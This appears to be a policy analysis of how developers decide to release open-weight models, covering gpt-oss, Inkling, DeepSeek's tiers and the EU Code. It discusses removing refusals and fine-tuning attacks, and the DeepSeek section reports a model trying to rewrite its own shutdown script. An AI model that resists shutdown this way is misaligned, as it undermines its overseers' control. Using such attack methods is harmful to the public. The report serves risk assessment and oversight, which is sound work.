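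OpenAI had already tried to make gpt-oss less capable in biology by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving the amount it used from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving worked, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had been trained on the full amount. The two models did about equally well in biology, so OpenAI could not credit the halving with keeping gpt-oss below High. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, but they didn't test this.

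### From the scores to a decision

OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with the company's best training methods.

It is less clear how the scores led to the conclusion. Wallace and colleagues say that their paper does not aim to settle the model's risk level, which OpenAI decides through a broader process that also considers threat models and available safeguards. But they say the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, they instead wrote that the results led them to believe the release would do limited new harm. This change may only be editorial. They don't explain in either version what result would have counted against release.

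In the forum post *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research accepts that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models in biology, but not that the tests ruled out High capability. The researcher estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight deserve the High label, and about a 35% chance for o3.

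The researcher nevertheless tentatively supported the release, weighing harm against benefit much as described earlier. The researcher guessed that the release would cause around 2,000 extra deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, but that its value for safety research would save more lives over the longer term. These are one person's rough guesses. Still, the researcher doubted that the model was below High and leaned towards releasing it anyway, which shows that "below High" and "acceptable to release" are separate judgements.

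People who replied to the post disagreed about how the test scores were misleading. One thought OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss to do well on benchmarks, and that a model this unreliable posed almost no risk. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, argued that written tests miss skills such as handling a pipette without contaminating the sample, so nobody really knew how much these models would help. Both objections apply equally to other open models, so they weaken OpenAI's claim about its High capability threshold more than its comparison with those models.

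### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR (2025) later published its own account of the review.

The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from a trial run on o4-mini. They could also question the OpenAI researchers in a one-hour session. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the reviewers' comments. This made the review more useful than comments on a finished study, because the reviewers could still influence the experiments. But METR wrote its recommendations before seeing how gpt-oss performed.

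OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned better ways to draw out dangerous abilities or additional tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. This ruled out a long laboratory study with novices, for example. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities and took no view on whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its review helps readers judge how well OpenAI looked for danger but not whether the danger it found was acceptable.

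METR made 17 recommendations: seven on drawing out more ability, six on additional tests, one on a safeguard, and three requests for information. It marked six as urgent:

- Check that the ProtocolQA results were robust. An earlier version of the test had overstated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.
- Train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA. OpenAI added the procedures with inserted mistakes.
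- Show how scores change when the model gets more computing power per question. OpenAI published this for biology, where having the model answer many times and taking the most popular answer did not help.
- State what resources the imagined attacker has. OpenAI set out its assumptions about money, skill and data.
- Separate refusals from lack of ability. OpenAI reported results for a version that had only undergone refusal removal.
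- Publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and justify the use of ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained what ProtocolQA measured but did not publish the criteria.

METR counts the first five as done and the last as partly addressed. Without these changes, readers would have had a flawed version of the most important test and no way to tell whether the model was refusing or unable to do a task.

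The published counts of adopted recommendations do not match. METR says that OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. In the model card, OpenAI gives only combined figures for all reviewers, reporting that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. These figures are also inconsistent with METR's. If 17 of the 22 recommendations and six of the 12 urgent ones came from METR, the other reviewers would have made five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged or relabelled some of them. The discrepancy does not matter to the release decision, but outsiders cannot resolve it from the published record.

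### Why one test mattered so much

Two of METR's urgent recommendations were about improving ProtocolQA or training for it, and in a third it asked OpenAI to justify using the test. METR explains that ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts.

One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from OpenAI's criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this, replying that the test gave a safety signal it could not get elsewhere and that removing it would leave a major gap. Keeping the test was the more cautious choice only in one sense, because a test that models keep failing also keeps them below the threshold. OpenAI reduced its dependence on a single test by introducing TroubleshootingBench with this release, and both o3 and gpt-oss also scored below the experts on it.

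It is also somewhat unclear which expert score a model has to beat. OpenAI based the human scores on 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience. Wallace and colleagues describe 54% as the 80th percentile of expert scores, while OpenAI calls it the consensus score in the model card and reports that the median expert scored 42%. The choice made no difference for gpt-oss (28%) or o3 (39%), which both scored below the median expert. But a model slightly better than o3 could beat the median expert and still fall short of 54%, and its developer could choose which expert score to use after seeing the result.

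### The unpublished thresholds

After the paper was published, METR again raised the lack of stated criteria. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. Setting thresholds before seeing the results is the right way to avoid choosing convenient ones afterwards. But OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, how it had chosen them, or how it had registered them, so outsiders have to trust that they exist and that the company applied them.

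OpenAI lists clarifying its criteria among the recommendations it adopted, but METR says that OpenAI has not published clear criteria and, when asked, described its decisions as a "holistic process". Some judgement is unavoidable because test scores relate only loosely to real attacks. METR suggests a compromise that seems reasonable, in which a developer could update its thresholds regularly as long as it shared them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. OpenAI could have done this without revealing anything useful to an attacker, because the thresholds contain no biological information.

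METR also points out that OpenAI assumed an attacking group that could spend millions of dollars on computing, and did not ask METR to consider anyone with greater resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. A malicious user who could never have paid for that training can then use the weights for free. Wallace and colleagues recognise that ordinary scientific training can increase dangerous abilities as a by-product, but their test covers this only up to the budget they assumed. This is a serious omission for open weights, because publishing modified versions is one of the main things people do with them.

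METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but OpenAI did require one material change. When discussing the missing criteria, METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI treats unpublished drafts as confidential. The request may have been routine, but the change removed information about the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met.

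### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Both models accept text, images and audio. The company's main test for release was whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It did not publish an absolute limit comparable to OpenAI's High threshold.

Thinking Machines did look beyond test scores in one respect. It says that matching existing models is not sufficient, and that it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues had acknowledged this gap in their own study, where they treated scores as the only thing that determines a model's added risk. But Thinking Machines supports its conclusion on access by saying that equally strong or stronger models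 were already available to download. This shows that people could already get the harmful abilities, but it doesn't show that the new models made them no easier to use.

The company describes three kinds of evidence. Its internal tests covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats and hacking; general misuse; and harmful requests in 17 languages across text, images and audio. In the first category, it tested both what the models knew and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. It reports that the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

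Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. Apollo Research tested for behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, such as scheming and sabotage. Only FAR.AI worked on the dangers that worst-case fine-tuning is meant to measure, trying to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. Thinking Machines says that none of the four found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models, and that those testing safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker.

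Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study is the part of its work closest to what OpenAI did. The company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its tests in the dangerous fields. It calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, and its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) refers to "refusal-suppressed variants" meant to show what the model can do without its safeguards. The modified models gave no new help with the dangerous tasks and stayed comparable to other open models.

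This test removed Inkling's refusals but did not train it in a dangerous field. The gpt-oss scores give a rough idea of what such a test can miss. Web search and biology training raised the refusal-free gpt-oss's scores by between two and nine points on OpenAI's four tests. A nine-point gain would not make a weak model dangerous, but it is larger than many of the gaps between competing models, and a relative rule depends on those gaps. An attacker might get more or less out of Inkling than OpenAI got out of gpt-oss.

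OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 and its contemporaries. By the time of Thinking Machines' release eleven months later, in July 2026, people could download much stronger models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. A developer could therefore release a more capable model than in 2025 and still claim "no material added risk" relative to existing open models. Thinking Machines expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and says it will publish a more detailed framework that includes conditions for stopping a release.

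### The numbers that Thinking Machines published

Only three of the dozens of scores in the Inkling card concern safety. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT and 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, both of which test whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also scored 95.9% on the harmless part of FORTRESS, which checks that a model doesn't refuse ordinary requests. Its adversarial score was higher than those of the other open models in the card, including Kimi K2.6 at 65.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 36.0%.

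These results are respectable, and they matter to companies that want to build products on the model. But they are almost no evidence of whether it was safe to publish the weights, since users can train the refusals away. The developer published no scores from its biology or hacking tests, for either the original or the modified models, and did not name the models it used for comparison in those tests.

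Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) also gives scores only for refusals and reaches the same conclusion in nearly the same words. Yet accessibility is a more pressing question for this smaller model, because it scored 40% on a general index of ability against Inkling's 41%, and a compressed version runs on a single high-end chip, while the full-sized Inkling needs at least four. The card does not show how Thinking Machines weighed that difference, if it did.

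Outsiders can get some indirect evidence of Inkling's hacking ability from its general scores. In an advanced test of working at a computer's command line, a skill that hackers also need, Inkling scored 63.8%, behind two other open models, Kimi K2.6 (71.3%) and GLM 5.2 (82.7%). It would be surprising if Inkling were the best open model at hacking. But Thinking Machines suspects that much dangerous biological ability comes from particular documents in the training data rather than from general intelligence. If that is correct, Inkling's general scores are little help in judging its biological ability, and readers would need the unpublished biology scores.

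### What an outsider can check

| | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for release | Below High and no significant advance on open models in biology; the cut-off for High is secret | No material risk beyond existing open models; no published definition of "material" |
| Assumed attacker | Published | Not published |
| Training method | Described in outline | Described in one sentence |
| Scores in dangerous fields | Published, with comparisons | None |
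| Models used for comparison | Named | Not named for the dangerous fields |
| Outside review | METR's own account, approved by OpenAI; SecureBio's findings as reported by OpenAI | Four named testers; findings as summarised by the company |
| Result that would have stopped release | Not published | Not published |

OpenAI published its scores for gpt-oss, so critics can dispute its case on specific grounds. They can point out that the case depends on two tests of fixing procedures, that gpt-oss led the open models on those same tests, or that o3 was a doubtful reference. The Redwood researcher used OpenAI's results to reach a different conclusion from OpenAI's. Thinking Machines has kept private the evidence that would support its conclusion about Inkling, so critics can only accept or doubt the company's word. The conclusion may well be right, and Inkling's general scores make it plausible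 for hacking.

Publishing scores does not make a release decision well founded, and it was easier for OpenAI to publish because its results were reassuring. Thinking Machines may have had a reason to withhold its results, since detailed results in dangerous fields can show attackers which model to choose. But that would hardly justify leaving out every total score. OpenAI published total scores for gpt-oss and three rival models while withholding the training data and the fine-tuned weights.

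Because both companies released their weights, other researchers can run their own tests. They can remove the refusals cheaply, and some of the hacking challenges are public. They cannot fully repeat OpenAI's study without its private biology questions, training data and training software. If an independent team finds a dangerous ability that the developer missed, the model will already be available for anyone to download.

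## What do developers' written policies require when a result is bad?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines published most of their reasoning on or after launch day, once they had made the decision. With a written policy, a company commits itself earlier, ideally before anyone knows how the next model will score. The policy sets out which results call for action, what the company must then do and who decides. DeepSeek published such a policy in December 2026, with separate rules for open weights. A month earlier, Concordia AI and Z.AI had issued guidance in which they ask for tougher testing. OpenAI's and Meta's policies cover all their releases, hosted or open.

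### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek offers its models as hosted services and as downloadable weights. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on large-scale risks. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), each form of release now needs its own approval, so approving a model for the website does not approve its weights for download.

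The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, or swaying powerful people's decisions. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists self-copying, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the pursuit of power under loss of control.

DeepSeek compares the candidate in each field with the strongest downloadable models and the leading closed models. It ignores overall rankings, so a model that is mediocre in general but unusually good at hacking still gets a high tier for hacking. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of what each tier requires.

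| Tier | The model's position in a risk field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, a test without guardrails, consideration of staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

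A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. To estimate how close the model comes to making that outcome possible, DeepSeek looks at where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), traces this method to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

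DeepSeek also combines its test results with a model of how each harm could come about. For every harm, it records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the marginal contribution of the release, and the cumulative contribution. Recording the cumulative contribution is useful because small permitted increases can add up over many releases. But DeepSeek has committed only to recording it, and no limit on it appears in the published accounts.

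DeepSeek's rule for every tier is that it will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. It can then pause the launch, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

### A tier is not a measure of danger

The tiers depend on what other companies have released, while the red lines are meant to be absolute, so the two can lead to different conclusions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a red line is set at 70 on a 100-point hacking test. The best downloadable model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 85.

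| Candidate's score | Tier | Distance from the red line |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1 | 15 points below |
| 66 | L2 | 4 points below |
| 75 | L2 | 5 points above |
| 87 | L3 | 17 points above |

The candidate that scores 75 is past the red line but only in the middle tier, L2, because closed models are even further past it. Only L3 explicitly requires a safety margin, so DeepSeek would have to rely on the general rule against unacceptable risk to stop this model. The ethics committee would have the red-line analysis and would presumably refuse to approve the release. The candidate that scores 66 is a harder case. It is four points below the red line, but that gap may be no more than measurement error, and the published conditions for L2 do not specify how large the gap must be.

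The tier can also exaggerate the danger. If the best closed model scored 40 and the red line were still 70, a candidate that scored 42 would be L3. DeepSeek could publish the candidate's weights after documenting its 28-point margin below the red line. L3 therefore requires evidence rather than prohibiting release, although it may amount to a ban in practice when frontier models are already dangerous.

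If a careless competitor published a model that scored 75, a DeepSeek candidate that scored 72 would fall into L1, the lowest tier. It would not need the committee's approval, even though it would be past the red line. The general rule would still apply, and Liu reports that even an L1 model has to pass the relevant safety assessments. But the people running an ordinary assessment would have to notice the problem without the red-line analysis that the higher tiers require.

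DeepSeek could close this gap by requiring a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of ability, regardless of what competitors have released. The tiers would then determine only how much extra checking a model gets.

### Testing without guardrails is not worst-case fine-tuning

DeepSeek tests every open-weight candidate in all four fields with the service's guardrails switched off, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those guardrails, which can make a large difference. Concordia AI evaluated a DeepSeek model in November 2026 and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails. ChinaTechNews reports that the rate was 12% with filters active.

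Switching off the guardrails doesn't remove the model's refusals, because those are part of the weights. None of the accounts of DeepSeek's policy by 程, Liu, 观察者网 or ChinaTechNews mentions a requirement to remove refusals or to train the model in a dangerous field, though the 12-page text could contain one that all four left out. Based on these accounts, DeepSeek could satisfy its policy without running the kind of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

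This could put a model in the wrong tier. The untuned gpt-oss scored zero on one test because it refused every question, and a model that did the same would rank below almost any reference model on that test. If DeepSeek compared only the models as shipped, it might rate the candidate L1 and publish the weights without asking the committee. Training a model to refuse more often would then lower its tier, even though an attacker can cheaply remove the refusals.

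DeepSeek may well avoid this in practice. Testers can rephrase a request, use a version of the model from before its safety training, or treat a refusal as missing data. The red-line analysis also covers who might misuse the model, and a careful analyst will consider attackers who fine-tune it. But this analysis starts only at L2, after the comparison that a model's refusals can distort.

DeepSeek's method of judging its test results has a similar problem. The company asks what the model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. Liu illustrates the difference between the first two questions with a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to. The lack of that tendency is reassuring in a hosted model, but an attacker can train it into a model with open weights. For open weights, then, only the answer to the first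 question is reliable, and only if the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

DeepSeek's safeguards vary just as much in how long they last. At L2 the company rightly gives priority to measures that still work after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data holds up fairly well, but training the model to behave safely works only until somebody undoes it. DeepSeek also relies on licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm. These may deter companies, but they won't deter someone planning an attack with a biological weapon. It is also unclear how the terms would apply, because DeepSeek has so far released its weights mainly under the MIT licence, whose standard text doesn't restrict how people use the software.

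### Who decides at DeepSeek

An internal AI ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It also oversees the policy, considers major revisions to it and receives reports of serious incidents.

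DeepSeek says it keeps the teams that evaluate safety separate from those that manage releases, which makes it harder for a product manager to pressure a tester. But people from the model and product teams sit on the committee and help decide whether to publish. They know the model best, and they also have the most to gain from a launch. None of the accounts mentions an outside member on the committee, a veto for the safety staff or a right of appeal.

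The committee has wide discretion. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek uses expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. At L2, the company must consider a staged release but does not have to carry one out. At L3, it must document the margin internally, but it has published no minimum. The committee could therefore approve a release by calling a thin margin sufficient, without anyone outside the company seeing the figure.

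DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, confirming that it has assessed the model under the policy. The card must name the risk fields covered, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release. The wording of the commitment seems loose enough to allow either an argument that readers can examine or a much less useful card that only reports that the model passed.

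### What Concordia AI and Z.AI ask for

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues say developers should treat the missing test, worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning, as "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal states, because an attacker will have the same access.

The requirement follows from the three zones described earlier, because the green zone has to cover maliciously fine-tuned versions of a model as well as the original. A developer cannot honestly call the risk from those versions acceptable unless it has tried to produce them or at least has strong evidence about what they could do. In the yellow zone, the developer can also host the model while continuing to evaluate the weights. A model that crosses a red line enters the red zone, and the suspension lasts until the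 developer reassesses it.

The four kinds of attacker in the framework help explain what the fine-tuning should imitate:

- Ordinary users run the model as they find it, with published jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers work on a single machine and use public tools for cheap fine-tuning and for editing a model.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it that lets it act as an agent.
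- Well-resourced actors also have private data, and as much money and computing power as a team that develops models.

A provider that hosts a model can give some of these people access and deny it to others, but publishing the weights gives everyone access. Tse and colleagues therefore want the developer to test against the most capable group.

That is a very high standard, because the strongest attacker in the framework has resources on the scale of a developer's, more than OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. To imitate that attacker fully, a company would have to put roughly as much effort into making its model dangerous as it put into developing it, which no company is likely to do before every launch. But the framework sets no minimum budget, training time or number of attempts, so a developer could run one modest round of fine-tuning and claim to have completed the necessary step.

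The framework also calls for a lower capability threshold for open weights. Fine-tuning shows how much ability an attacker can get from the weights. The lower threshold accounts for the larger number of people who could use that ability and the lack of anyone to stop them, so applying both does not count the same danger twice.

Tse and colleagues leave open raising the threshold later if outside researchers and defenders make good use of the model. They give no formula, and ask the developer to weigh the setting, the attackers, the ability and society's resilience together, rejecting a separate pass mark for each. This is realistic, but it makes a decision very hard to challenge, since a developer can always say it gave one consideration more weight than its critic would.

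Under the guidance, a developer should also not rely on an old assessment after a material change to the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools available to the model or form of release, and should retest the affected parts. Publishing the weights of a model that was previously only hosted is such a change, so clearance for the hosted version would not carry over. Estimates of residual risk should also show wider uncertainty for open weights, because researchers still cannot reliably tell how long safety training will survive.

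The framework applies only to open-weight models near the frontier in a dangerous field, and its requirements ease as models fall further behind. Models well below the closed frontier need only simplified evaluation, while those that exceed it need outside audits and the most intensive testing. DeepSeek also uses closed models as a reference, and both approaches have the same weakness when the frontier itself has passed a red line. Unlike DeepSeek, Tse and colleagues omit loss of control from their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse.

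All of this guidance is voluntary. Z.AI also has a commercial interest, because it develops open-weight models and helped write the standard by which people may judge them. The framework even uses Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 to illustrate a staged release. The advice may still be sound, since a developer knows which tests it can afford to run, and asking for adversarial fine-tuning adds to Z.AI's own costs. But a developer has less reason to propose numerical limits that could block its next product, and the framework contains none.

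The guidance may already have influenced DeepSeek. The company's list of the benefits of open weights, as 程 reproduces it, follows the framework's opening summary almost phrase for phrase, including the point about avoiding a single point of failure. Concordia AI helped write both frameworks and evaluated DeepSeek's model at the company's request. If DeepSeek drew on the newer framework for its case for openness, it is striking that the accounts of its policy contain nothing about adversarial fine-tuning.

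### The rules at OpenAI, Meta and Google

The large American companies wrote their policies mainly for hosted models, but some of the rules matter even more for open-weight models. All three companies revise these documents, so the 2025 versions described here may not apply to their next launches.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies the same capability levels regardless of how the company releases a model. A model reaches "High" if it could make an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" if it could open a new one. Before deploying a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also requires them during development. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

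A High rating comes close to a ban on releasing a model's weights, though the framework contains no explicit ban. If OpenAI published the weights, it would lose the guardrails and theft protection it relies on for its most capable hosted models. To release a High model openly, it would need a safeguard in the weights that an attacker could not remove with further training, and researchers have not produced a reliable one.

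The framework requires testers to estimate what an attacker could get out of a model by using a version that hardly ever refuses, which amounts to refusal removal. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also trained the model in biology and hacking. OpenAI judged that the result stayed below the High threshold, so it has not yet had to show what it would do with an open-weight model that failed.

OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Having to announce the change is useful because it may make OpenAI more reluctant to lower its standards. But OpenAI would still judge whether the other conditions are met, and its requirements could come to depend on what a careless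 competitor releases.

The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework has the clearest rule against release. It classifies risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons as moderate, high or critical. Meta may release a moderate-risk model with suitable precautions. It must not release a high-risk model, defined as one that would significantly help someone towards a catastrophic attack but would not be enough to make one possible. Meta instead limits access to a small research group and tries to reduce the risk. If the risk is critical, Meta stops development.

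Meta judges a model's risk after taking its precautions into account. A model might therefore count as moderate risk behind a filter but high risk if Meta published the weights, since users could then run it without the filter. The rating depends on whether assessors count only the precautions that would still work after users download the model. If they also count refusals that users can remove, the clear rule against release may never apply.

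Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends protections against weight theft for models that reach its critical capability levels. Google also publishes open-weight models, called Gemma. Publishing a model's weights would defeat those protections, so the framework implies that a model that reached one of these levels would have to stay closed.

| | DeepSeek | Concordia AI and Z.AI | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, February 2025 |
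|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Matching the best open or closed model in any risk field | Risk in the yellow or red zone | High capability | High risk after precautions |
| Fine-tuning attacks | Not mentioned in the detailed accounts; all open-weight candidates face tests without guardrails | A necessary step | A version that rarely refuses; OpenAI added training for gpt-oss | Method left largely to Meta |
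| Consequence | Extra analysis and approval at L2; no weights without a margin at L3 | Restricted or staged access, then suspension | No deployment without sufficient safeguards | No release |
| Who decides | A committee of company staff | The developer | Company leaders, on advice | Company leaders |
| Main discretion | The size of the margin | Where each zone begins and how hard to attack the model | What counts as High, and whether to relax the rules | What counts as significant help |

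In all four columns, the developer or people who work for it make the final decision. The columns differ mainly in how those people could reach a convenient answer. DeepSeek's staff could accept a small margin, while OpenAI's leaders could decide that a worrying score falls short of High.

### Do rules that a company can rewrite bind it?

Critics of these policies can reasonably say that a promise a company makes to itself, and can change at any time, is no constraint. DeepSeek's policy disappeared from the company's transparency page within a day. 观察者网 noticed this on 4 December and had to work from copies that other people had saved. Its report gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting an error or moving a file, so the removal does not show that it has dropped the policy, but nobody outside the company could have prevented it from doing so.

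Liu doubts that companies will strictly enforce their own commitments in a competitive market, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Neither DeepSeek's policy nor OpenAI's has been publicly tested by a model that is both dangerous and commercially valuable. DeepSeek published its tiers before it had used them to withhold any weights, and OpenAI's fine-tuned model did not cross its policy's threshold.

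Companies sometimes delay work on a model because of their own safety rules, or at least out of caution. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards. Anthropic, which keeps its leading models closed, postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. Neither case involved publishing weights, and a two-month delay is a much smaller sacrifice than permanently giving up a release.

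A better argument for written policies is that outsiders can check a published rule, though how far this is true depends on the rule. DeepSeek's tiers are fairly easy to check, because once the weights are out, anyone with enough computing power can compare the model with the open and closed models of the time. If DeepSeek called a model L1 in hacking and independent testers found that it beat every earlier open model, the mistake would be obvious and embarrassing. OpenAI's High level is harder to check, because the company has not published the criteria that METR asked for.

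Outsiders can easily verify a relative tier because the other models are public, but the tier is a poor measure of absolute danger. The safety margin at L3 is a much better one, but DeepSeek does not publish the full analysis. Outsiders could therefore confirm that a model belonged in L3 without knowing how wide its margin was or whether it was real.

Another weakness is that outsiders can usually check open weights only after release. Exposing a broken promise may damage the developer's reputation and make it more careful next time, but it cannot undo the release. Outsiders also cannot easily check a decision to withhold a model, because they don't have it.

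Published rules therefore constrain a company a little, mostly by making a breach visible and giving cautious employees something to cite in an argument. They would constrain it more if the developer showed an outside evaluator the thresholds, the fine-tuning results and the margin before launch, and dated and kept every version of the policy. The model card for DeepSeek's next release should contain the promised confirmation and the reasons for publishing. The card would be far more informative if DeepSeek also included the model's tier in each field and said whether anyone had tried to bring out dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning.

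## What does the EU Code of Practice require before weights are released?

A developer can rewrite or delete its own policy, but in the European Union it must also obey the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them and limit their large-scale risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission on 10 July 2025, details how developers can meet these duties. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that it complies in some other way.

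Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the developer sets its own risk limit and justifies it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer may publish the weights only if it finds the risk acceptable under that limit. The chapter contains no pass mark for worst-case fine-tuning. Independent experts led the drafting. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text, which has ten commitments, each with numbered measures, and four appendices.

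### Which open-weight models the chapter covers

The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which in EU law means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The usual test is training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). That is a hundred times the threshold at which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

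A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. When it notifies, it can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. This could matter a good deal for open-weight models, because the best of them are some months behind the best closed models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply, including any duty under the Act to run a worst-case test. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

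In a statement the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, the chapter's chairs say they drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the compute threshold within a few years and ask the Commission to narrow the scope, for example by raising the threshold. That would spare weaker developers a lot of work, but compute is a crude guide to what an attacker could get out of a model. If dangerous biological ability comes largely from particular training documents, as Thinking Machines suspects, a model outside the scope could still become dangerous after fine-tuning.

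The Act exempts developers of less capable open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative if they are based elsewhere. To qualify, they must publish the weights and architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, and they must not charge for it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

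None of this relief extends to models with systemic risk. The Commission justifies the relief on the grounds that open models support research and provide transparency. This reasoning is much weaker when the danger is misuse, because publishing a model's weights lets attackers retrain it as well as letting researchers inspect it.

The Commission counts a download as placing a model on the market, so a developer can't avoid the duties by giving the weights away. People who fine-tune the model afterwards take on duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Almost no attacker or hobbyist will use that much, so the original developer's assessment may be the only one. The duties began on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI published gpt-oss, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

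### Testing an imagined model

Suppose that the developer of Model A, from the earlier worked example, has signed the Code, trained the model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and wants to publish the weights. On the 100-point test of dangerous biology skills, Model A scores 20 as shipped, because it refuses most of the questions. It scores 50 with its refusals removed and 58 after worst-case fine-tuning, with an error of 4 points. All these numbers are invented.

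The developer first identifies risks (Commitment 2) and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's policy covers nearly the same risks. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. Appendix 1.3 lists things that can make a risk worse, including the release strategy, how easily an attacker can remove the guardrails, and how many people might want to misuse the model. The plan to publish the weights therefore affects the assessment from the start.

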